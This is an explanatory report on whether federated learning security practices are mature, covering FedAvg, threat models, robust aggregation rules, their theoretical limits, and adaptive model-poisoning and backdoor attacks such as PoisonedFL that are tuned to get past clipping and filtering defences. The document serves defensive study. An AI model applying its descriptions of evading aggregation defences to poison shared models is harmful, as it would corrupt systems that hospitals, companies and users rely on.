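# Are security and validation practices for federated learning mature enough to be standard in deployments?

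## How federated learning works, who can attack it, and what standard practice would mean

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A coordinator, which is a server and the organisation that runs it, combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, whose most useful data, such as typed messages and photographs, are private and often too large to upload. Hospitals, drug companies and national laboratories have since used the method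 to learn from one another's records without sharing them.

Keeping the data in place removes one large risk, that an intruder or an employee could copy a central store of it, but two others remain. A client can corrupt the shared model by sending a manipulated update, which is called poisoning. The updates or the finished model can also reveal something about the underlying data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, that the basic method carries no formal guarantee of privacy. Researchers have built defences against both risks. Whether those defences are mature enough to expect in every deployment depends on who the attacker is and how one defines "mature".

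### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. First, the coordinator selects some of the clients eligible at that moment; a phone, for instance, may check in only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model and a training program. Each runs the program on its own data. The coordinator then combines the updates into an aggregate, dropping stragglers once enough clients have reported. Finally, it applies the aggregate to the shared model. For a typical application on phones, their survey gives 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training.

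The basic rule for combining the updates is federated averaging (FedAvg), which comes from the 2016 paper. It was still the most widely used rule when Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, surveyed more than 200 papers. Suppose client k holds nₖ training examples and finishes its local training with the parameters wₖ. The new shared model is then

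wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where the sum runs over the clients in the round and n is the number of examples they hold between them. It comes to the same thing to average the updates with these weights and add the result to the old model.

In a simple example, two clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 1.0. Client A has 100 examples, and its training moves the parameter to 1.4. Client B has 300 examples and moves it to 0.8. Each client is weighted by its share of the examples, so the new value is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.95. If A falsely reports 41 instead of 1.4, the shared value jumps to 10.85, even though B holds three quarters of the data. A could also send its honest 1.4 but claim 2,700 examples, which would raise its weight to 0.9 and the result to 1.34. Nothing in the formula limits how far one client can move the average, and a coordinator that never sees the data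 cannot check a client's claim by counting its examples.

In FedAvg, each client can pass over its data several times in small batches, taking many training steps per round where simpler schemes take one. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, averaging separately trained neural networks sometimes fails. When they trained two digit recognisers from different random starting points, each on its own 600 images, the average of the two performed badly. When both began from the same starting point, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the coordinator sends out a common model at the start of every round.

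In the two-client example, the honest answers pointed in opposite directions. Honest clients usually disagree like this because their data differ. People type differently, and hospitals treat different patients. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) or heterogeneous. A federation can still learn from heterogeneous data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter language model that four US supercomputing sites fine-tuned on chemistry tasks, with each site holding a different group of tasks. Over eight rounds of ordinary FedAvg, the error measure on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model outperformed every site's own model.

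That run had no attackers, but heterogeneity does harm when there are some, because a coordinator that looks for suspicious updates has to distinguish malicious clients from unusual ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that heterogeneous data give poisoners more opportunity and weaken both robust aggregation (combining rules that limit the influence of a few bad clients) and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what a release reveals about any one person, achieved by adding noise).

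### Many phones or a few organisations

Federated learning can be cross-device, where the clients are very large numbers of consumer devices, or cross-silo, where they are a few organisations. The differences below, mostly from the 2019 survey, determine which defences are possible.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Participation | A device will probably take part only once in a training task | A client can take part in every round |
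| Identities | The coordinator does not address devices by identifier | Every client has a name |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a round's clients | Few |
| Who runs the coordinator | Usually the company behind the app or operating system | A member, or a contractor the members accept |

The boundaries between cross-silo and cross-device systems are loose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for cross-silo systems with hundreds of members, and stresses that a cross-device coordinator has only limited control over which devices participate. The cross-device coordinator therefore cannot build up a track record for each client, which weakens any defence that compares a client's update with its earlier ones. It also cannot bind clients by contract. A cross-silo coordinator can do both, but it may have so few clients that one bad member supplies a fifth of the updates.

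Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is the best documented cross-device system. Google both makes the app and runs the coordinator. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), all at Google, report that the company has trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models using federated learning with differential privacy, for features such as next-word prediction. They also describe production systems at Apple and Meta, and have proposed redefining federated learning around clients' control of their data instead of its location.

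The AI Structural Biology Network is an example of a cross-silo system, in which drug companies train models that predict how proteins and small molecules fit together. In its first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned a public model, OpenFold3, on their own confidential structures. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also reported the partnership. The software company Apheris runs the coordinator on FLARE, NVIDIA's federated learning toolkit. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, a company could join a training cycle only after passing security approvals, and no round advanced until all five had reported. The network has since grown to nine members. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* page reports that the shared model scored 10 to 11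 percentage points higher on two accuracy measures than the best public model Apheris tested. Apheris is describing its own product, but its account is good evidence that such systems run on real commercial data.

### Four adversaries

The attacker in the example above is a malicious client. It sees its own data and every model the coordinator sends it, but not the other clients' updates. It can change anything it sends. It may try to make the model fail outright, or it may plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The literature often uses the broader term "Byzantine client" for one that may send anything at all, whether it is hostile or just broken. In a cross-device system, the phone's owner is rarely equipped to keep an intruder out, according to a briefing on federated learning by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog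 (European Union, 2025).

The coordinator sees far more, because in plain federated learning it receives every update individually, and an update can reveal a client's data. In their original paper, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model whose inputs are word counts, where the non-zero entries of the update can show exactly which words a user typed. They conceded that clients must still place some trust in the coordinator. How much depends on what the coordinator is willing to do. An honest-but-curious coordinator, as Daly and colleagues define it, follows the protocol but may store and analyse whatever it receives. A dishonest one breaks the protocol, for example by skipping a promised safeguard or sending out a doctored model that makes the returning updates easier to read. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack by a dishonest coordinator. The attack relies on the usual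 assumption that clients apply whatever parameters they receive without checking them.

An outsider who controls neither a client nor the coordinator can still attack the connection between them, for example from a compromised router. The attack can be passive, where the outsider only reads the traffic, or active, where a "man in the middle" alters it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists both among the threats to a federation. If the channel is unprotected, a passive attacker sees what the coordinator sees, and an active one can poison the model as a malicious client could. Ordinary web security already protects against most of this. *FedPoP* (2025), a scheme that lets clients prove they took part in training, assumes secure, authenticated channels and names HTTPS as the standard way to provide them.

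The last adversary has only the finished model. It may be able to query the model, or it may have the parameters themselves. Avent and colleagues note that a cross-device model can end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and that owners or intruders have full access to some of them. This adversary can't change the training, but it can try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or to extract pieces of that data.

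One party can have more than one of these roles. Every client receives the intermediate models, so it can attempt any attack that a holder of the finished model could, and can do so before training ends. In the drug companies' network, the participating members own the resulting weights, so the party best placed to probe the model for a company's secrets is a competitor that helped train it.

Each defence answers some of these adversaries and leaves others alone:

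| Defence | Malicious client | Coordinator | Outsider on the network | Holder of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | Limits the pull of a minority | No | No | No |
| Screening of single updates | Rejects or down-weights suspicious ones | No | Only if tampering shows in the update | No |
| Secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates) | No | Hides single updates from a curious one | Not its purpose | No |
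| Differential privacy | Caps the size of an update as a by-product | Only if the clients add the noise | Not its purpose | Limits what the model reveals about one person |
| Trusted execution environment (isolated hardware that can prove which code it runs) | In part, if clients use one | Shuts out the machine's operator | Not its purpose | No |
| Encrypted, authenticated channels | No | No | Yes | No |
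| Validation of data and model | Can catch damage before release | No | Can catch damage before release | Can find some leaks before release |

None of them addresses all four. Papers often say so where they state their assumptions. *MedHE* (2025), a scheme for healthcare, protects against a curious server and an eavesdropper, but explicitly excludes clients that send poisoned updates and outsiders who alter messages. *FedPoP* also excludes poisoning, so installing either scheme would not by itself make a hospital secure.

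Avent and colleagues recommend combining defences so that one still holds when another fails. For example, a coordinator that runs its part of a cryptographic protocol inside trusted hardware may keep the updates private even if attackers break either the hardware or the cryptography, but not if they break both. However, defences can conflict, as when secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a screening tool needs to inspect.

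### A yardstick for standard practice

Whether a defence is ready to be standard needs a test, and the following one is this report's own. A defence passes if it has:

1. a specification precise enough to implement;
2. maintained software;
3. reported use in production;
4. known costs and known conditions of failure;
5. a way for others to check that the control is on.

Specifications need to be precise because a small ambiguity can ruin a model. The original pseudocode for FedAvg writes its sum over all clients, although only a sample takes part in each round. A programmer who summed over the sample but divided by everyone's data would get averaging weights that add up to the sample's share of the data instead of to 1. If the sample held a tenth of the data, a single round would shrink the model's parameters to about a tenth of their size. With a few thousand phones out of millions, it would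 shrink them to almost zero. Software also needs upkeep. While preparing the drug companies' run, Apheris found a memory leak in a component of FLARE that could have stopped the training partway, and contributed a fix to the project.

Production use matters because federated learning research relies heavily on simulation. Few researchers have access to a fleet of phones or a consortium of banks. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) compared the problems studied in the 200 most cited cross-silo papers with those raised in 21 interviews with people involved in such projects, and found that they did not match. On drawbacks, Kotevska and colleagues warn that differential privacy can materially reduce a model's usefulness. They add that newer methods meant to ease this trade-off have worked in controlled settings, but not yet in the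 largest deployed systems.

The fifth part is the hardest to meet. A client can inspect what its own device sends, but it cannot see what the coordinator does with the data. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current systems offer little means of verifying the coordinator's work, so neither users nor outside auditors can fully confirm the promised privacy properties. Users have to trust the coordinator to apply any safeguard that only it can see, and a dishonest coordinator might not.

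This yardstick measures only defences, so a consortium whose defences all pass could still fail because of a problem with a contract. Kotevska and colleagues, from US national laboratories and industry, use a different five-part framework for the federation itself: purpose, agreements, data, risk handling and operations.

"Standard" can also mean three levels of obligation. An available option is a software feature that the deployer may switch on. A default requirement is a control that is on unless the deployer records a reason for leaving it out. A legal duty applies regardless of the deployer's preference. For example, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that decide how personal data are used to provide data protection "by design and by default". Despite that wording, the article prescribes no particular federated defence, and the European Union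 briefing leaves the choice of safeguards to a case-by-case assessment. The duty also covers only personal data. The drug companies' protein structures are trade secrets, so their protection has to come mainly from contracts and the controls the companies choose.

Kotevska and colleagues argue that deployers should choose controls to address an explicit account of the threats, not adopt them by default. Their example is a system that three US nuclear security laboratories use to train language models jointly. The sites share only model weights and manage the remaining risk with release reviews and other controls. The objection is fair against a rule without exceptions, since three laboratories that vet one another face less risk from a poisoned update than a keyboard app open to anyone with a phone. But a default requirement, as defined here, allows exceptions. A deployer who wants to leave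 out a control must provide such an account of the threats, and otherwise must use the control.

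## Robust aggregation of updates from untrusted clients

FedAvg doesn't limit how far one client can move the average, and choosing different weights doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the coordinator takes any fixed weighted sum of the updates, one Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the result any value it likes. For example, suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a one-parameter model, which add up to 4.2. If a fifth client wants the mean to be −3, the five updates must add up to −15, so it sends −19.2.

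An attacker who knows less can still distort the mean. If the fifth client simply sends 20, the mean rises from the honest clients' 1.05 to 4.84. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a minority of clients can move the result. The best-known rules date from 2017 to 2019, and most are simple enough to work through by hand.

### How the rules work

With the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the values that clients sent for each model parameter and takes the middle one. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the middle value stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the malicious ones are.

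The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time, but uses more of the data. As Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it, the coordinator removes the largest and the smallest fraction β of the n values and averages the rest:

gₖ = 1 / ((1 − 2β)n) · Σ x

where the sum runs over the values of parameter k that survive the trimming. With β = 0.2, the coordinator drops 0.9 and 20, and the remaining three values average 1.1. The fraction β has to be at least the share of malicious clients, and less than half.

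Krum compares whole updates. An obvious approach would be to pick the update closest to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends something enormous, which drags the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends that centre. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If at most f of the n clients are malicious, the score of update Vᵢ is

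s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where j runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ. The coordinator keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, which five clients with one attacker just satisfy. Each update then has two neighbours that count. The scores are 0.02 for 1.0 and for 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and for 1.2, and about 711 for 20. Krum breaks ties by the smallest client identifier, so the result is 1.0 or 1.1 depending on how the coordinator numbered the clients.

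Discarding four updates out of five is wasteful, so Blanchard and colleagues also suggested Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring ones. Averaging the four lowest-scoring updates gives 1.05, exactly the honest mean. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite about a dozen papers by researchers who prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. The theory came later than the method, with *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proving a robustness guarantee for a slightly adapted version. Bareilles and colleagues have since derived bounds for Multi-Krum itself.

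Rules that measure the overall distance between updates have a weakness in large models, because two updates with a million parameters can be close overall and still differ a lot in one parameter, where an attacker can concentrate its change. Bulyan (2018) addresses this by running Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averaging, for each parameter, only the selected values nearest to their median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3 clients to protect against f attackers, so protection against one attacker takes seven clients. Published descriptions disagree on how many updates the first step selects. *FedGraM* (2025) gives n − 2f, while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives n − 2f − 2. With seven clients and one attacker, the second step averages three values per parameter under the first description and keeps only one under the second. A programmer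 working from a secondary description could easily build a different rule from the one others tested.

Norm clipping is the simplest of the rules. The coordinator chooses a maximum length M (the "norm" is an update's length as a vector) and shrinks any longer update to that length, without changing its direction:

g → g / max(1, ‖g‖ / M)

It then takes an ordinary mean. With M = 1.5, the malicious 20 becomes 1.5 and the mean is 1.14. Clipping limits the size of a client's update but not its direction, so if the attacker sends −20 instead, the mean falls to 0.54, about half of the honest value. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that an attacker could search for the most harmful update within the limit.

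| Rule | Malicious clients allowed | Server's work per round | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | dn | 4.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | dn | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the trimmed share β | dn log n | 1.1 |
| Krum | f, if n > 2f + 2 | dn² | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging four | f, if n > 2f + 2 | dn² | 1.05 |
| Bulyan | f, if n ≥ 4f + 3 | Repeated runs of Krum | Too few clients |
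| Norm clipping, M = 1.5 | No fixed number | dn | 1.14 |

Here d is the number of parameters. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the computation needed for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, but only in terms of how it grows. For the drug companies' network of nine members, any of these rules takes trivial computation compared with training. Krum could tolerate three malicious members there, and Bulyan one. With 1,000 phones in a round, Krum needs on the order of a thousand times as much computation as the median.

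The median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as defined here, also give every client equal weight. A client gains nothing by exaggerating how many examples it holds, which was an easy way to cheat FedAvg, but a hospital with 100,000 records counts for no more than a clinic with 500.

### What the coordinator has to assume

Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all require the coordinator to estimate in advance how many clients are malicious. If the estimate is too low, malicious updates can badly distort the result. Suppose two of five clients are malicious and the updates are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 20 and 20. A trimmed mean set up for one attacker removes the 1.0 and one of the 20s, and returns 7.43. An estimate that is too high makes the coordinator discard honest updates. Random sampling makes estimation harder because the number of malicious clients varies between rounds. If a fifth of a large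 population is malicious and each round samples ten clients, at least five of them will be malicious in about 3% of rounds, which is enough to corrupt even the median.

*Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) proposes a variant of Krum that estimates the number of attackers instead of relying on a guess. It bases the estimate on the distances between updates, after discarding extreme values. Yang and Imam tested it with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, which is the most that Krum's condition allows. In most cases it was about as accurate as Krum and Multi-Krum. The attackers in these tests sent large random values, added noise or trained on flipped labels. None of them adapted to the rule, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who tries to distort the estimate.

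The original proofs also assume that honest clients have similar data. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues treat the honest updates as independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient (the direction in which the model's error changes fastest). The honest updates' typical distance from the true gradient must also be small, less than about a tenth of the gradient's length with 20 clients and four attackers. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best fit, so this condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on. Clients can compensate, up to a point, by computing each update from more examples.

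Where clients' data really are alike, the rules work well. Yin and colleagues considered n clients with N examples each, a share α of them malicious, and showed that the trimmed mean's error is of the order

α/√N + 1/√(N·n)

The first term is the error that the attackers add. The second is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without any attack. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the two terms are equal, ignoring constants. For the well-behaved (strongly convex) problems in the analysis, no algorithm can do better.

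That formula leaves out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about how honest updates vary, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d. For a model with a million parameters, this worst-case factor is a thousand, and the models people now train are much larger.

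### When the unusual client is honest

Now suppose five hospitals send 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0. All five are honest, but the fifth treats unusual patients. The mean is 0.88. The median and Krum both give 0.1, and the trimmed mean gives 0.13. Under these three methods, the fifth hospital has almost no effect on the model, although the other hospitals' data may not help its patients. Norm clipping with M = 1.5 preserves more of the fifth hospital's influence and gives 0.38.

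Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same effect in trained models. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits using 20 clients, none of them attackers, and made some digits much rarer than others. When each client held a similar mixture of digits, every rule reached about 98% accuracy or more. When the clients held different digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) to 82.6%, and the median to 80.4%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with these rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

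They then designed an attack to exploit this weakness. Five of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. Because the copies were identical to honest updates, no filter could tell them apart, but they made that client's data look far more typical than it was. Under this attack, plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 92.7% accuracy, while the two defences did much worse, with the median at 64.3% and Krum at 37.3%.

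A better rule can reduce the problem but not remove it. In the example of the five hospitals, suppose the coordinator knows that one of them may be lying. The honest mean is 0.1 if the liar sent 4.0, and 1.1 if the liar sent 0.0. The coordinator sees the same five numbers in both cases, so any output must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two means. The impossibility proofs also construct two situations that look identical to the coordinator but have different right answers.

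*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) measures a rule's quality by a robustness coefficient κ. If f of the n clients are attackers, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' mean must be at most κ times the honest clients' variance, whichever n − f clients are honest. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for one attacker among five clients. In the first example, the honest clients' variance is 0.0125, so the best possible guarantee is an error of at most 0.06. In the hospital example, if the 0.0 is the lie, the variance is 2.8 and the best possible guarantee is 0.97. This guarantee is 15 times weaker with the same number of attackers because the honest clients disagree more.

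The coefficient also explains why some rules failed without any attackers. For the trimmed mean, κ shrinks towards zero as the expected number of attackers falls. For the median and Krum it doesn't, so they can miss the mean of varied clients' updates even when every client is honest. The exact values are still uncertain. For 17 clients with four attackers, the bounds in Bareilles and colleagues put κ between 1.6 and 8.4 for Krum, and between 1.8 and 5.3 for Multi-Krum (averaging 13 updates). Multi-Krum has the better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so these bounds don't settle which rule has the better worst case.

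More training doesn't remove the error. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are cases where the final error is at least of the order

δζ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share, ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ, and μ describes the curvature of the problem. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula.

Heterogeneity also lowers the number of attackers that a federation can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the honest clients' disagreement with two numbers. G² is the part that stays even when the model is at its best fit, and B² is the part that grows with the size of the average gradient. They proved that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee unless the malicious share is below

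1/(2 + B²)

For any guarantee to be possible, the share of malicious clients must be below 1/(2 + B²), which is the familiar one half when B = 0 but only a quarter when B² = 2. Below that limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), where f of the n clients are malicious. With 20 clients and four attackers, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples this error, and a fifth attacker would then make any guarantee impossible. Four robust rules were tested in a digit recognition experiment where each client had examples of a single digit, and all four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

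These limits have an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. The honest clients' gradients are then all zero at that model, so G² is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that robust training can reach the true optimum in this case, provided that B² and the malicious share are small enough. They argue that today's large neural networks usually have enough parameters to fit the data this well. That is plausible for recognising digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but less convincing for hospital data, where patients with identical records can have different outcomes and no model can predict them all.

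### Mixing the updates first

Some defences handle heterogeneity by making clients' updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, puts clients into random groups of size s, averages each group's updates, and applies the rule to the averages. This reduces the differences between honest clients, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average, so the share of contaminated averages can be up to s times the share of malicious clients. If 20% of clients are malicious, groups of two can leave up to 40% of the averages contaminated, and groups of three up to 60%, which is more than a robust rule can tolerate.

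In the digit experiment without attackers, using groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the copying attack, it raised the median's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% and Krum's from 37.3% to 53.2%. Despite these gains, both rules still did worse than plain averaging.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, deterministically replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. This takes about as much computation as Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the method reduces κ to the same order of magnitude as the theoretical minimum for any of the standard rules. The paper also tests it on digit recognition with 17 clients, four of them malicious, under very uneven data and five attacks. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that hurt it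 most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so Krum alone was useless against the attack that hurt it most. Mixing helped every rule, but bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. Even the best combination was 19 percentage points less accurate than training without attackers, on a task that researchers consider easy.

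Mixing also does little for a single honest client that differs from all the rest. In the hospital example, the four hospitals with small updates are one another's nearest neighbours, so their mixed updates are all 0.1. The fifth hospital's mixed update is 1.1, and the median of the five is still 0.1. With bucketing in groups of two, the median is between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how the hospitals are randomly grouped. Both methods help more when many clients differ in many ways.

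### Attacks designed for the rules

Many early experiments used crude attackers who sent random or reversed updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, were the first to systematically study attackers who adapt to the aggregation rule. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the updates that push the aggregate furthest off course, and they tested it on four supposedly robust methods. They also tried two defences from research on poisoned data. One worked in some cases, but neither worked well enough in the others.

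Other attacks from the same period hid small, steady pushes within the natural variation between honest updates. Defence designers responded by reducing that variation. In one approach, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient. With the usual setting, this averages over about ten steps, which removes much of the random noise in a client's updates but not the real differences between clients. In another approach, centred clipping, the coordinator limits how far each update may lie from a guess at the honest mean, such as the previous round's aggregate. In tests on uneven data by Karimireddy and colleagues, centred clipping was the only robust rule that kept nearly all of its accuracy, scoring 98.8% without attackers and 91.5% under the copying attack. They strongly recommended it for practical federated learning. Its weakness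 is that someone has to choose the clipping radius, and the right radius depends on how much the clients differ.

Attackers then adapted to these defences too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, observed that the newer defences all clip updates, filter them or both. Their attack tunes the malicious updates to do as much harm as possible within the limits the defence enforces. They report that it broke centred clipping, with and without bucketing, and a method that combines momentum with robust averaging. It also broke two filters that reject whole updates, FLAME and FLDetector. Some versions of the attack did not need to know which defence the coordinator used.

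*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, presents PoisonedFL, an attack that needs even less information. The attacker doesn't have to know the defence, the honest clients' data or their updates. According to the paper, earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out. In two that it examined, more than a third of the parameters switched direction from one round to the next late in training. PoisonedFL pushes in the same direction throughout training and adjusts its strength to avoid rejection.

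In the first worked example, the malicious 20 was not itself the median, but it shifted the median from the honest value of 1.05 to 1.1. A malicious −20 would have shifted it to 1.0. An attacker that always sends 20 moves the model slightly too far every round, and these errors can add up, whereas the shifts would cancel if it alternated between 20 and −20.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports experiments with PoisonedFL using 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, six runs against norm clipping produced models that were wrong 89% to 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Against FLAME, the error was 81% to 87%. The paper also reports tests of two defenses designed for this attack. Limiting the total change in the model had little effect, and an adapted attack got past detectors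 that looked for PoisonedFL's characteristic pattern.

Combining defenses may not be enough either. *MPAF* (2022), an earlier attack that uses fake clients, still noticeably reduced accuracy when the coordinator used both norm clipping and the trimmed mean.

These results don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that the damage will be proportional to the disagreement among honest clients. But they do show that calling a rule "robust" is not evidence that it will withstand a determined attacker. There are still two reasons not to dismiss the rules. First, fake clients made up a sixth of the total in the PoisonedFL experiments, and few real attackers may be able to control so many. Second, nearest-neighbour mixing, which has the strongest theory behind it, was not among the eight defences in the PoisonedFL tests or the targets of the 2024 attack.

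### Testing the rules with ByzFL

These results are hard to compare because each group of researchers has used its own code, attacks and data. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers a common test bench in an open-source Python library. The library has ten robust aggregation rules, including the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and centred clipping, and can apply bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing or two kinds of clipping before aggregation. Its attacks include reversed updates, flipped labels and two that make malicious updates resemble honest ones, which the library can tune to do the most harm to the rule under test. A single configuration file holds all the settings, including the number of attackers and the unevenness of the data, so others can repeat an experiment exactly.

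The library scores each rule by its worst result over all the attacks in the test. This matters because a rule can do well against one attack and badly against another. In an example from González and colleagues, the trimmed mean with clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing faced two attackers alongside ten honest clients with very uneven data. It did well against one of the tuned attacks but badly against the other two attacks they tried. The score is still somewhat generous because, for each attack, it uses the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in training, and a real coordinator would have to know when to stop to get that accuracy. The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* also used the highest accuracy.

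A demonstration in the library's documentation shows that the protection can be modest when there are few clients and their updates differ. Three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for the first parameter, so their mean is 4. A fourth client sends −4, the honest mean with its sign reversed, which lowers the plain mean to 2. The trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and returns 2.5, reversing only a quarter of the shift caused by the attack.

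ByzFL is a research tool, and the experiments in this section are simulations on public datasets. They can show that a rule fails, but not how it would perform over months of use with real clients who join, leave and change. Norm clipping is already used in production in Google's private Gboard models, although mainly to protect users' privacy. Training with differential privacy requires a limit on the size of each client's update.

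## How much damage poisoning does under production conditions

In the experiments where PoisonedFL defeated norm clipping, the attacker controlled a sixth of all clients. Since 2022, researchers close to deployed systems have argued that no real attacker could control that many, and that realistic attackers do little harm. They have good evidence for untargeted attacks on a very large fleet of phones, provided the coordinator clips the updates. Their evidence is weaker for backdoors and small federations, and it hardly covers consortia of companies.

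### The case that realistic attackers do little harm

The argument began with *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), two of whose four authors worked at Google. The researchers studied untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to make the model worse on everything. They classified attackers by what they know about the model, whether they can alter updates or only training data, and whether they adapt during training. They judged two of the eight combinations to be realistic.

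A data poisoner corrupts the data on a device but leaves the training software alone. This attacker can't see the current model and prepares the bad data once, before training starts. A model poisoner breaks into the device, reads every model the coordinator sends it and can return any update. Model poisoning is more powerful but much harder to carry out, because the attacker has to defeat the device's security, stay hidden from anti-malware services and keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

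Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of compromised clients at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier attack papers assumed as much as 25%, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The lower figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

They then simulated both attackers on three public datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, sorted by writer), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives the model's accuracy when the coordinator used the plain mean, with no defence.

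| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. The FEMNIST figures above come from its introduction, but a later passage gives losses of about 5 percentage points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks by damage. The 0.01% in the CIFAR10 result for model poisoning makes sense only as a frequency of attack, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

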